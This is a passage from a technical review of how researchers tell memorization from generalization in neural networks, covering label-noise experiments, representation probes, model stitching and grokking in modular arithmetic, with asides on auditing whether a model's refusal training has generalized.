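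The first learner has no random noise. Its estimate for each verb moves steadily from equal probabilities for all words toward the verb's true probabilities. In 85% of runs, the classes separated before individual verbs diverged, for the following reasons:

1. At the start, the estimates for all the verbs are identical.
2. Once they begin to move, verbs of the same class stay closer together because their true probabilities are more alike.
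3. The test for classes asks only whether distances between classes are reliably larger than distances within them. Even minute distances can pass.
4. The test for individual verbs requires the average distance within a class to exceed a fixed threshold of 0.01, which takes longer.

The apparent priority of classes therefore comes from similarities in the data and from comparing a relative test with an absolute one.

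The second learner sees words one at a time, so chance affects its estimates. After n observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of a word as (count + k)/(n + 1,000k), where a larger k keeps the estimates closer to the initial equal probabilities. If k is 0.001, a single observation raises the probability of the observed word to about 50%. Two verbs of the same class whose first observed words differ are then about 0.34 apart, far above the threshold. If k is 1, the probability rises only to 0.2%, and the distance is about 0.0002. Chance differences then stay below the threshold while the shared class pattern builds up. Classes came first in none of the runs with k at or below 0.1, in 40% with k at 0.5 and in 70% with k at 1.

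Jian and Manning had used a k of 0.5 for their baseline, so a different k might have reversed its result. But the two values are not directly comparable, because the effect of k also depends on vocabulary size.

Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulation shows only that the order of the two changes does not reveal whether a model memorizes verbs separately or learns abstractions first. The data were synthetic, so the simulation does not show which GPT-2 does, and they say that transformers may still learn abstractions first. They also doubt that the question is well posed for networks, because a network that learns how "give" behaves already learns much of what it shares with "sell".

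Held-out examples provide better evidence when researchers know the true rule. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an invented grammar with exactly 2 million valid strings. A model that had learned only the grammar would need log₂(2,000,000), or about 20.9 bits, to encode any of them. Needing fewer bits for a training string is a sign of memorization. Early in training, the number of bits needed for training and held-out strings fell together toward 20.9. In the two larger models, training strings later needed fewer than 20.9 bits, while held-out strings needed more bits than before. These models generalized before they memorized, which the researchers could establish because they had written the grammar.

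### Calibration and causal tests

Since no internal pattern has a fixed meaning, a detector needs either a causal test or calibration on networks already known to have memorized or generalized. In *ReSi*, an example of calibration, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained groups of networks with different shares of random labels and tested whether 24 similarity measures could tell the groups apart. A score of 1 means that every pair from the same group was more similar than any pair from different groups. CKA scored 1.00 on an image classifier but only 0.59 on a language model that judged the sentiment of movie reviews. Aligned cosine similarity scored 0.45 on the image classifier and 0.99 on the language model. No measure did well across all of the benchmark's tests and types of data, so calibrating a detector on one kind of network is weak evidence that it will work on another.

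A calibrated signal can be useful without being a cause. For example, some attention patterns predict which rule a model will follow but do not cause the model to follow it. An ablation would have corrected the auditor's mistake in the two-layer example. Place accounts for 99% of the variance in the second network's hidden layer, but setting the place unit to zero changes no output. Setting the theft unit to zero makes every output zero.

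Lampinen and colleagues point out that causal tests can also overlook weak or complex features. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools that favor strong, simple features, and a forceful intervention on one feature can mask the contribution of others. Finding a direction that controls refusal therefore does not rule out a second, weaker mechanism that matters on other requests.

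## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

To calibrate a detector of memorization, researchers need to know which examples a network has memorized. They usually repeat the random-label experiment but randomize only a chosen share of the labels, train the network until it fits nearly all the labels, and compare its internal activity with that of a network trained on the true labels. If the network classifies a picture of a frog as a truck because the picture had that label in training, it must have memorized the label.

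The researchers also know the true class, so they can analyze the same picture under both labels. If a layer's representation of a frog picture labeled "truck" is close to those of other frogs, the layer still reflects the true class. If it is close to those of other pictures labeled "truck", the layer reflects the memorized label. The researchers can be less certain about correctly labeled pictures, because the network may have memorized some of those too.

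Fewer labels are wrong than are randomized, since a random label is sometimes right by chance. With ten classes, randomizing 80% of the labels changes about 72% of them.

### Networks trained on true labels are more alike

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained two groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10. One group learned the true labels, and the other learned a single shared set of random labels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

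To compare two networks at a given layer, they used canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Any weighted sum of a layer's units gives one number per image. CCA finds the weighted sum in one network and the weighted sum in the other whose values correlate most strongly across images. It then finds the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on, which yields a series of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, ... between 0 and 1. The distance between the layers is

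1 − Σ αᵢρᵢ,

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for directions that account for more of the layer's activity. A plain average would give equal weight to the many directions that kept changing after the network's performance had settled, which Morcos and colleagues regard as noise.

Invertible linear transformations do not change these correlations. The two networks that represented theft and place on different scales would therefore have a CCA distance of 0, even though their cosine similarities were nearly opposite. CCA revealed the difference between the two groups of image classifiers, but cosine and Euclidean distances did not.

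All the networks were about equally similar in their early layers. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more similar to each other than those trained on random labels were. Two networks that had memorized the same random labels were no more alike than a memorizing network and one trained on true labels. The memorizing networks produced nearly identical outputs for the training images but disagreed about new images, which suggests that each had stored the labels differently.

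An auditor could not easily use this result, because it requires several networks trained on the same data from different starting points. Morcos and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on true labels and found a correlation of −0.96 between CCA distance and test accuracy. They suggest that the distance might predict test accuracy without a test set. But wider networks were more alike and more accurate, so the correlation may reflect width alone.

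### When and where networks store wrong labels

*On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy et al., 2021) uses a measure called manifold capacity, which needs only one network. At any layer, the representations of a class's images form a cloud of points. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns each class to one of two groups and looks for a flat boundary that completely separates the two groups' clouds. Such a boundary is harder to find when there are more classes per dimension of the layer. The layer's manifold capacity is the largest ratio of classes to dimensions at which most such assignments still have a boundary. Capacity is higher when the clouds are small, extend in few dimensions and have uncorrelated centers.

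The capacity measure has a floor of 0.04 when 50 images are sampled from each class. In N dimensions, a flat boundary can typically split up to 2N unrelated points in any chosen way. If the images in each class have nothing in common at some layer, each image counts as a separate point, and the capacity is 2/50.

Stephenson and colleagues computed the capacity for mislabeled images twice, grouping them first by training label and then by true class. In a network called VGG-16, trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the results changed during training:

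- **At peak test accuracy**, grouping by training label gave a capacity near the floor. Grouping by true class gave about the same capacity as for new images. The network even classified many mislabeled images correctly, against its own training labels.
- **At the end of training**, the last few layers separated the images by training label, and their separation by true class had worsened. The early layers had barely changed and still grouped the images by true class.

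They then reset the weights of the last convolutional layer to their values from earlier in training and left the rest of the network unchanged, including the three layers above it. This restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its earlier peak. Because this test is causal, it supports the claim about late layers better than the geometry does.

The paper also explains why networks learn wrong labels late. At first, a network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities. At this stage, the label-dependent part of the update to a weight between a hidden unit and the "truck" output depends on the difference between the unit's average activation for images labeled "truck" and its average for all images. If 250 real trucks each raise the unit's activation one step above average, their contributions add up to 250. If 250 random images labeled "truck" are each one step above or below average,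 their contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 16 in either direction, so the correct labels dominate early learning.

Other studies disagree about where memorization happens. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) attributes it to a small set of neurons spread over various layers, generally not the final ones. *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization* reports that all layers start to memorize wrong labels, but the earlier ones stabilize sooner.

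Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, addressed the dispute with model stitching. This method joins the first layers of one trained network to the remaining layers of another and trains only a small connecting layer between them. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) had shown that two networks trained the same way from different starting points can be stitched at any layer with almost no loss of accuracy. Gupta and colleagues compared networks trained on partly wrong labels with networks trained on clean labels, using four architectures and three image datasets.

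Removing the noise from a network's early layers drastically reduced memorization and improved generalization. Removing it up to a certain depth made the network generalize about as well as one trained without noise. A network with noisy early layers and clean later ones could not memorize perfectly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that later layers dominate memorization, but that early layers matter just as much for generalization. Early layers also affect memorization, probably because later layers store wrong labels in a form that depends on the exact representations they receive, so changing the early layers can disrupt the stored labels.

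Successful stitching is weak evidence that two networks represent the same things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They also succeeded with clustered random noise. Stitching results are therefore more convincing when they show that an exchange removed an ability than that two layers were compatible.

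### Better information than the outputs show

If early layers still group mislabeled images by true class, a probe might recover the correct labels even when the network outputs wrong ones. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on eight combinations of network and image dataset. They varied the share of random labels from 0 to 100% and trained three copies of each network without regularization. The networks had about 340,000 to 40 million weights.

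Their probe works as follows:

1. For each class, collect a layer's representations of all the training images that carry that label, including the wrongly labeled ones.
2. Find the directions, starting from the origin, that account for 99% of the variation in those representations.
3. For a new image, measure the angle between its representation and the space spanned by each class's directions.
4. Predict the class with the smallest angle.

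The probe is trained on the same corrupted labels as the network. The table shows the probe's accuracy on new images with true labels, at the layer where it did best.

| Network and images | Network, all labels true | Network, 40% random | Probe, 40% random | Network, 80% random | Probe, 80% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 97.9% | 73.3% | 96.5% | 32.1% | 83.4% |
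| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.7% | 61.4% | 81.9% | 25.6% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 43.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8% | 20.5% | 31.4% | 3.4% | 5.0% |

When 20% to 80% of the labels were random, the probe was more accurate than the network in every combination except ResNet-18 at 20%, where it was 0.3 percentage points less accurate. Ketha and Ramaswamy use the term "latent generalization" for correct information that a probe can read from a network's representations even though the network's outputs are wrong.

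Part of the explanation is probably that the wrong labels are spread evenly across the digits. When 40% of the digit labels are random, about 64% of the images labeled "3" are still threes, and each other digit makes up only about 4%. The probe therefore learns to associate that label mainly with threes, provided the layer still represents the mislabeled images by their true class. In the middle of the digit network, the probe gave the true class for over 90% of the training images, although 36% of them had wrong labels.

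This did not happen in AlexNet trained with 40% random labels, where the probe that did best on new images corrected fewer than 1% of the wrong training labels. The network's representations of the mislabeled images had apparently come to match their memorized labels, while its representations of new images were still more useful for identifying the correct labels than its own answers were.

The gains look larger than they are for two reasons. The researchers chose the best layer by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly favors the probe. More importantly, the probe can beat a memorizing network's outputs without using anything the network learned. When more than 20% of the labels were random, the probe beat the trained network's outputs even when applied to an untrained network, because layers with random weights preserve much of the information in an image.

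The better comparison is between the probe's accuracy before and after training. Training on corrupted labels usually raised the probe's accuracy in at least one layer, so most of the networks had learned something general. The digit network with 80% random labels is an exception, even though its jump from 32% to 83% is the largest in the table. The probe did even better on an untrained copy of that network, so the jump shows only that training had not destroyed the information.

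Five standard probes reached broadly similar accuracies, and none was consistently best. The researchers also reversed the experiment: they took networks trained on true labels and built the probe from random ones. With AlexNet, this probe reproduced the training images' random labels with high accuracy, although the network had never seen those labels. It was much less successful with the digit and clothing networks. Being able to read arbitrary labels from a layer therefore does not show that the network memorized them.

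### Moving the information into the weights

A probe might succeed because it computes something that the network's final layer could not. Ketha and Ramaswamy prove in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) that their probe is nonlinear. It effectively adds up the squares of a representation's components along each class's directions, while a network's final layer computes only weighted sums.

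They therefore built a simpler probe with one vector per class. Each vector follows the direction in which that class's representations vary most, measured from the origin, and points toward the class average. The probe predicts the class whose vector v has the largest dot product with the representation h. A classifier's final layer also computes dot products with h, using its weights in place of v. The researchers could copy the vectors into that layer, set its biases to zero, and get a network that makes the same predictions as the probe without further training.

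In most of the networks, this edit immediately improved accuracy on new images during the later part of training. In the networks with reported accuracy on the corrupted training labels, that accuracy generally fell to about the share of labels that were correct. The edited networks no longer reproduced most of the wrong labels, even though only the readout had changed, as in the two-layer example.

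ResNet-18, the most modern network tested, was an exception. Its late layers held no better information than its outputs, and with less label noise the edit made the network worse. The nonlinear probe had done best in the earliest layers, where its accuracy was already high before training and in one case hardly changed afterwards. Much of ResNet-18's latent generalization may therefore be information about the image that the network had done little to process.

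The second paper also tracks the probes through training. In most networks, the first probe's accuracy rose with the network's accuracy on new images, and both peaked early. The network's accuracy then fell sharply as it fitted the wrong labels, while the probe's fell less and leveled off higher. The accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, trained by gradient descent on the same corrupted labels, often fell along with the network's. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that this probe was also fitting the wrong labels.

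Many networks that were edited partway through training lost some of the improvement when training resumed on the corrupted labels. The experiments did not include transformers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that memorizing wrong labels does not override the ability of transformer language models to reason.

Good representations could mislead an auditor, because a model can have them even when its outputs are memorized. Ketha and Ramaswamy caution against using their probe to predict how a model will perform in deployment.

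### Adding and removing wrong labels

Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels*, tried to measure memorization directly from the geometry. Their method, Topo², counts loops in the shape formed by a network's representations of test images, with separate counts for loops that connect different classes and loops within a class. In synthetic data, the cross-class count was 157 when the classes had the same center and 34 when they were far apart, so this count mainly reflects how often neighboring points belong to different classes.

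The study's main strength is that it changes the amount of memorization directly. The researchers first trained networks without the wrongly labeled images. These networks reached about 96% accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and 91% on CIFAR-10, and reproduced about 0.4% of the wrong labels. The researchers then continued training with the wrong labels included, and the cross-class count rose in all three runs, from 90 to 221, from 91 to 254 and from 111 to 219.

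The reverse also worked. A network trained on SVHN had memorized 99.9% of its wrong labels and classified 63% of new images correctly. After further training on only the correctly labeled images, it reproduced 11% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images rose to 92%.

In a third test, the researchers continued training a CIFAR-10 network on the wrong labels alone. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 4%, which they interpret as a collapse of the representation. But 4% is below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network may instead have learned to avoid the true class, because a wrong label never matches the true class. To do this, the network would need to keep the class information.

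They also fitted a formula for the cost of memorization:

accuracy = accuracy without memorization − C × η/(1 − η) × m,

where η is the share of wrong labels in the training data and m is the share of those that the network has memorized. C was about 0.38 on three datasets. If half the labels are wrong and the network memorizes them all, it loses about 38 percentage points. C is not a constant of nature, however. In CIFAR-10 networks it fell from 0.47 to 0.34 as the width grew from half to twice the standard size. One network trained on all the labels from the start was also 5 points more accurate than one that had memorized about as much later. And the formula requires m, which a researcher can calculate only by knowing which labels are wrong.

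The loop counts are less informative than the interventions. In one SVHN run, the cross-class count fell from 181 to 81 late in training, while the share of memorized labels rose to 99%. In a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean labels, the count started at 178 and ended at 48, while networks trained on noisy labels ended at 198 to 225. A network can therefore have a high count either because it has memorized wrong labels or because it has not yet learned the classes. The count barely improved predictions of test accuracy once the memorized share was known.

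The within-class count is even weaker. Random noise gave an average count of about 30, similar to trained networks. The count also varied between 16 and 26 when the researchers changed only how often they tested a network during training, which altered the random order of its training data. Test accuracy changed by about one percentage point. Some of the study's other results also come from a single training run.

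### Memorized examples with correct labels

The measures in these experiments can separate extreme cases, such as groups of networks trained on true labels from groups trained on random ones. Memorized safety behavior is harder to detect because its training labels are usually correct. If a model refuses a request to steal office documents only because it memorized that request, its output is still the one the intended rule would give. Grouping the representations by training label and by true class, as Stephenson and colleagues did, would give the same groups. A probe that recovers the correct answer would also match the output.

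The explanation for why networks learn wrong labels late also doesn't apply to refusals. Random images labeled "truck" have little in common, so their contributions cancel and the network has to store each example separately. Harmful requests paired with refusals share many features, some relevant and some accidental, and a network can learn any of these early. Because the refusals are identical, it can learn a shortcut, such as refusing any request that mentions an office, and a detector calibrated on random labels might well count that as generalization.

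Networks may memorize correct labels in different layers from wrong ones. Feldman and Zhang found that most of the memorization of CIFAR-100's ordinary labels happened below the last layer, but in most of Ketha and Ramaswamy's networks, replacing only the last layer changed the outputs substantially. The two studies used different networks and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the difference is real, a detector trained to locate memorized wrong labels could check the wrong layers for a memorized refusal.

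## Grokking: how a memorizing network comes to generalize

Memorized examples with correct labels are hard to recognize in an image classifier but easier to recognize in small arithmetic tasks. A network can memorize a table of correct sums, fail on the sums left out of the table, and then learn to add much later in the same training run. Researchers can therefore compare a memorizing network with a generalizing one that has the same training data and the same perfect training accuracy.

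### The original observation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, results wrap around as on a clock, so 90 + 10 is 3 modulo 97. The networks received each number as an unrelated symbol and had to learn from the examples how the numbers relate. A network trained on half the division table fitted nearly all of its training examples within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the rest of the table barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near 1,000,000.

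The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose nearly together. When the training data contained 25–30% of the entries in a table of permutations, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, networks needed less than half as much data to generalize as they did with most other changes to the training method. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks did not generalize within the allotted training, even with 95% of the table.

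### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The finished network adds a and b as follows:

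1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. Each pair of values is a point on a circle.
2. It combines them with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This adds the two angles.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
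4. It adds these values across the frequencies to get a score for each answer, and the highest score wins.

The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one scores about 1.4.

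Much of the evidence for this algorithm comes from patterns in the weights and activations. For example, a simple formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in 433 of the network's 512 hidden neurons. The ablations are more convincing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores significantly raised the network's loss, a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct answer. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly interference.

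### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing which frequencies mattered, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training and measured two further losses:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the output scores keep only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low if the general rule alone gives good answers.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the scores keep everything except the key frequencies. It is low if the network can fit the training pairs without the rule.

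These are progress measures, internal quantities that track a mechanism forming before behavior changes. They divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

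During memorization, the network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, it starts to depend on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorized, so the excluded loss rises. It still answers new sums badly because the memorized components also affect those answers. Test performance improves during cleanup, as weight decay removes these components.

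At epoch 9,000, a behavioral test would have suggested that the network had only memorized, while both internal measures showed that it had already learned much of the rule. But the researchers could compute these measures only because they had analyzed the finished network, and they say they had no way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

### Why the rule replaces the memorized answers

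*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers an account of why a network keeps changing after it has fitted its training data. The loss can keep falling after every training answer is right, because larger scores for the correct answers make the network more confident. Larger scores usually require larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation, and it is efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. If a network contains two circuits that both fit the training data, training with weight decay gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

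On this account, grokking occurs when the general rule is more efficient than memorization but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed that these conditions are enough to produce grokking in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. They gave the memorizing table a faster start but required twice the weight for it to produce the same scores, and the test loss fell long after the training loss. When the general table was less efficient instead, the test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, there was no delay.

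The account also predicts a critical dataset size, above which a general rule is more efficient than memorization. Each additional example makes memorization less efficient but doesn't affect the efficiency of a rule that already covers it, so memorization should be more efficient only for very small datasets.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so they could only memorize, and others on enough data that almost all of their output came from the trigonometric rule. To produce a given score, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the others did not. The results varied widely with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.

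The theory's most surprising prediction was "ungrokking". The researchers took a network that had learned addition perfectly and trained it further on a small subset of the same correct sums. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. As the theory predicted, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, because stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more without changing which one it penalizes less. Evidence that a model learned a rule may therefore be out of date after further training on a narrow dataset, even if every example in that dataset fits the rule.

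Near the critical size, the two circuits might also end up equally strong, so that the network answers only some new sums correctly. The theory allowed for this "semi-grokking" but didn't require it. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least 6 ended this way, and one network settled at a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

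The critical size can vary with a network's training history, however. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had first learned the rule kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits form.

### Pruning the memorizing neurons

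In those experiments, the memorized answers and the rule agreed on every training pair. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made them disagree by replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the 9,409 sums modulo 97. Without any regularization, the network reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and also got nearly all the sums it hadn't seen right.

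The researchers identified the neurons responsible from their weights. Each neuron has three lists of 97 weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the answer. A neuron that takes part in the trigonometric rule has weights that rise and fall like a wave. To measure this, they decomposed each list into waves of different frequencies, with strengths u₁, u₂ and so on, and computed the inverse participation ratio:

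Σ|uᵢ|⁴ / (Σ|uᵢ|²)².

The ratio is 1 if a single component has all the strength, and 1/97, or about 0.01, if all 97 components are equally strong. A neuron's score is the average of its three ratios. In the network that both memorized and generalized, the scores formed two separate groups, one high and one low.

Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong answers but stayed accurate on new sums and on correctly labeled training pairs. Its overall training accuracy leveled off near 65%, the share of training pairs with correct labels. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, accuracy on new sums fell, but the network kept reproducing the wrong answers. This is strong evidence that different neurons supported the two behaviors. The separation was incomplete, because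 the low-scoring neurons also canceled unwanted terms in the output of the wave-like ones. Removing them could therefore affect the network's confidence even where its answers stayed the same.

With enough weight decay, the network first fitted all the training answers and learned the rule, then forgot the wrong answers. It ended with 100% accuracy on new sums and about 65% on the training data, because it gave the true sum for pairs whose training answer was wrong. Almost all of its neurons then had high scores. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales each neuron's activity, also suppressed the wrong answers, but the low-scoring neurons remained and the network only reduced their influence on the output. Counting these neurons without measuring their influence would have overestimated how much the network's answers depended on memorization.

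Whether both solutions coexist depends on the training method. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a similar network on 80% of all pairs with 10% of the training answers random, and varied the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Correctly labeled training pairs | Wrong training answers | New sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fitted | memorized | about 0% correct |
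| 0.0001 | fitted | memorized | almost 100% correct |
| 0.0005 | fitted | ignored | mostly correct |
| 0.001 | training failed | training failed | training failed |

Unlike Doshi and colleagues' network, Wang and colleagues' network did not generalize without weight decay. The loss function may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy, and Doshi and colleagues had found that networks need more regularization with cross-entropy than with the squared error they used in their main experiments.

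Wang and colleagues also found that the loss on wrongly labeled examples can initially fall faster than the loss on correctly labeled ones. In the image classifiers described earlier, by contrast, correct labels dominated early learning. The order in which a network fits its examples is therefore not a general sign of which ones it has memorized.

### Is weight decay the cause?

The efficiency account relies on weight decay, but grokking can occur without it, as it did in Power and colleagues' million-step division run. Nanda and colleagues found that their own networks did not grok without some form of regularization. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that ordinary training may also favor efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does.

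Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose a different cause. In what theorists call lazy training, a network's weights move so little that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ stands for the starting weights and ∇f(w₀, x) for how the output responds to small changes in them. Such a model can fit the training data with features that do not suit the task. In the later, rich phase, the features themselves change, and the network generalizes.

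In Kumar and colleagues' simplest example, a network must learn the square of one hidden combination of D input numbers. It needs on the order of D² examples to generalize with its initial features, but only on the order of D if it adapts them. With a number of examples between these two, it can fit the training data early and generalize only after its features have changed. They observed this delay without weight decay, while the overall size of the weights increased, both in this example and in a network trained on modular arithmetic. These results are difficult to explain if grokking requires the weights to shrink.

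They could also control the delay by scaling the network's output. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes training lazier, because small weight changes are then enough to fit the data. As they reduced this constant, grokking gradually disappeared, even in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. This shows that the delay depends on how soon the features change, but it doesn't explain why the features that emerge are the right ones.

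Work from 2025 made the two accounts look more compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift toward the rich one, which weight decay can trigger or speed up. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of training, treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point. Smaller initial weights or larger target values can remove the delay before generalization.

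*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that networks trained without weight decay sometimes begin to generalize and then abruptly stop, because rounding errors in converting scores to probabilities make many training examples stop contributing to learning. Limited numerical precision may therefore explain some earlier failures to grok without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal connection between the size of the weights and delayed generalization as unclear.

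### Traces of the rule in networks that still fail

Studies from 2026 suggest that memorizing and learning the rule overlap more in time than the three phases imply. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the frequencies within individual neurons. Each neuron's random starting weights mix all frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and eventually dominates. All the frequencies grow during memorization, at different speeds, so the memorizing network contains a noisy version of the final solution. Weight decay later removes the weaker frequencies.

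He and colleagues also found that their memorizing network answered a new sum correctly if the training data contained the same two numbers in reverse order, and failed on all other new sums. Because three quarters of all pairs were in the training data, most pairs in a random test set had their reverse there. A researcher who looked only at the average test score could have mistaken these correct answers for considerable progress toward learning the rule.

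*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) found that a network's hidden activations could be used to answer new sums before the network's own answers improved. Across 20 runs on addition modulo 31, test accuracy rose from zero to above 90% while training accuracy stayed at 100% and the training loss varied by less than 8%. At each stage, the researchers fitted a new readout to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. These readouts reached 90% accuracy on new sums more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The runs used an unusual training method with steps of fixed length, which keeps the weights moving even when the loss is nearly flat.

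Over the same period, the share of variation in the hidden activations that depended only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%. The network was accurate on most new sums even with this low share. The share did not need to approach 100%, since even one theoretically ideal type of network for this task has a share of only 40%.

A network can also contain traces of the rule without ever generalizing. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the wave patterns in the weights largely persist under label noise heavy enough to prevent generalization. Idealized models built from these patterns reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the trained networks. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present. But the researchers had to know what a correct solution looks like to build the idealized models, so some of the accuracy may come from that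 knowledge. The 0.40% figure matters more to an auditor because it measures how the trained networks actually perform.

In modular addition, internal evidence can distinguish memorizing from using the rule, and interventions confirm this. The method works because the researchers knew the rule and could look for it. Restricted and excluded loss, the inverse participation ratio and the share of activity that depends on a + b are all based on the mathematics of modular addition. Even here, Varma and colleagues could not identify the memorizing circuit directly because they did not understand how it worked, so they defined its contribution as whatever remained after subtracting the trigonometric part.

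The search carries over to other networks that learn the same task. Doshi and colleagues found similar wave-like input weights in transformers and deeper networks, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) cites a claim that transformers and simpler networks learn one common abstract algorithm for modular addition. The search is harder to apply to other tasks. When Doshi and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with partly wrong labels, weight decay again led it to ignore the wrong labels, but they had no comparable formula for the features that generalize. An auditor of refusal training also lacks such a formula, because nobody has written down the weights of a network that refuses all harmful requests and no others.

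## How well grokking measures work as detectors

To detect generalization in refusal training, an auditor would need measures that don't require a formula for the rule. Such a measure could predict generalization if it changed while the network still failed on new inputs. It could also confirm generalization if its values differed between networks that generalize and networks that memorize. In 2026, researchers tested several such measures on grokking networks, where they could check the results against test accuracy.

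### Representation and readout at different speeds

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separated each network's readout, its last layer, from everything before it. They trained small networks on modular addition, on combining rearrangements of five items, and on a parity task in which three of 40 positions determine the answer. They tracked four measures, which use the labels but no knowledge of the rule behind them:

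- The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions onto which one can randomly project the representations and still have an even chance of separating the classes with a flat boundary. A lower number means better-separated classes.
- Geometric measures describe the size, dimension and alignment of each class's cloud of points.
- A linear probe, trained on the same examples as the network, shows how well a different readout could do.
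- Label alignment is the CKA score between the similarities of the representations and those of the labels.

The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had already completed about 20–80% of its total fall on training examples and 5–50% on test examples. Label alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples during the delay, and this gap closed as the networks generalized. Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves slowly from the start, while the readout quickly adapts to the training examples.

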